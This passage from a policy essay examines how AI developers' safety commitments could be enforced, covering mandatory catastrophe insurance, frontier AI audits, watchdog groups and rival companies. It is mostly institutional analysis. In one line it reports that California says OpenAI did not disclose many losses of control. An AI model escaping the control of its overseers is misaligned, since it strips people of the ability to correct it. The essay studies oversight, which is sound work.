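The main opportunity comes from what economists call judgment-proofness: a company can't lose more than it owns, however much harm it does. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million. A safeguard that costs $600 million and halves the risk would reduce the company's expected loss by only $250 million, so the company doesn't buy it.

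Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $200 billion of insurance, priced at the expected cost of claims. The premium is $2 billion. The safeguard cuts it to $1 billion, so the company buys the safeguard. This happens only if the insurer can check that the safeguard exists and works. If it can't, the premium stays at $2 billion and the company doesn't buy the safeguard. Being insured may even make the company more careless.

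Trout finds several other reasons why AI companies take too little care, including the race for customers, overconfident founders, and the temptation to let others pay for safety research that benefits everyone. Ordinary insurance policies usually exclude the catastrophes that concern him most. He therefore wants a law that requires cover specifically for catastrophic risks and leads to one specialized insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual like the one that insures American nuclear plants. He would also bar a company from meeting the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because that insurer would have no independent reason to be strict.

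The nuclear mutual depends on conditions that AI companies don't yet share. Nuclear operators must buy property insurance and help pay for one another's accidents, and they run similar plants with decades of accident records. An AI insurer would have to price events that have never happened. Insurers also seem wary, since some have asked regulators about excluding AI risks from policies.

### What auditors would need

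Insurers, customers and prosecutors could more easily act if someone trustworthy checked the companies' claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that examine a company's confidential records, its security, the models it uses only internally and how it makes decisions. Outsiders who test AI models today mostly rely on public information. When they get more, they usually work under a private contract that lets the developer influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

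The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the leading companies move to the second level soon and say the top two are not yet feasible.

They say the field lacks quality standards and enough qualified auditors, companies have too little incentive to submit to demanding audits, and the technical methods for the highest levels don't exist. They also want a body similar to the one that inspects American accounting firms to oversee the auditors, with power to withdraw their accreditation. Its standards would need government approval.

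Companies could still shop around for a lenient auditor. The proposal calls for standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a search for other ways to pay auditors. In the Gujarat experiment, inspectors reported more honestly once the factories no longer chose or paid them, which suggests that changing how auditors are paid should take priority over the other rules.

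Audit findings also go out of date quickly. A developer can change its model or the software around it within days, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the facts behind them change.

Even a perfect auditor can only report a breach, so someone else has to enforce the commitment by refusing insurance cover, canceling a contract or suing. Brundage and some of his coauthors work for organizations that promote or conduct AI assessments, so they have an interest in more of them, though they say today's assessments can establish little.

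### What watchdogs can see

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It could do this because it only had to compare the framework with OpenAI's own safety report, and both were public. Watchdogs are good at finding such inconsistencies, and the work takes few resources. They can also spot promises that a company has quietly deleted.

Customers, insurers and campaigners can't see what happens inside an AI laboratory. Published documents could not have alerted them to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself learned of from the victim, or to the many losses of control that California says OpenAI had not disclosed.

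Watchdogs also lack a way to penalize AI companies. Like banks, these companies sell to millions of scattered users, and their business customers often depend on the product. Unlike Greenpeace in its soy campaign, campaigners therefore have no small group of buyers to win over. A critical report may embarrass a company, but it seldom gives buyers a simple reason to switch.

A dispute is a much heavier burden for a small group than for the company it criticizes. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and several other nonprofit critics, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. The question was fair in that case, but an organization with a few staff has to find lawyers and time to respond.

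Campaigners have had more effect when they could persuade an attorney general to act. If a law gave them standing to sue a company for breaking its framework, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for other industries, they would only need to persuade a judge. They would still need inside information, which an audit or a whistleblower might provide.

### Rivals as enforcers

Competitors understand one another's technology better than any campaigner does. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. But both companies had to consent to the tests, and testing a finished model can't show how well a company guards its weights or what it does with models it hasn't released.

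Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. It funds research, publishes guidance on safety practices and helps members share information about threats. Unlike the nuclear operators' institute, which inspects and scores plants, the Forum doesn't inspect or score members' laboratories. Antitrust law would make it risky for members to punish a company collectively, and a member that left could keep selling its models.

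The forum's members have some reason to want one another to be careful, because an accident at one company could hurt the others by turning the public against AI or provoking new laws. But they don't have to pay for one another's accidents, and they may gain customers when a rival has one.

Companies have instead begun to tie their promises to what competitors do. When Anthropic lacks a clear lead, for example, it will hold back only if all its close competitors have strong safeguards. If each competitor independently has a 90% chance of having them, the chance that they all do is 73% with three competitors but only 39% with nine.

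Such promises could also push standards up if one company's improved safeguards required the others to do the same. Companies would need a way to verify what their rivals were doing, and someone would have to penalize any company that failed to match the improvement. The current promises include neither verification nor penalties of this kind.
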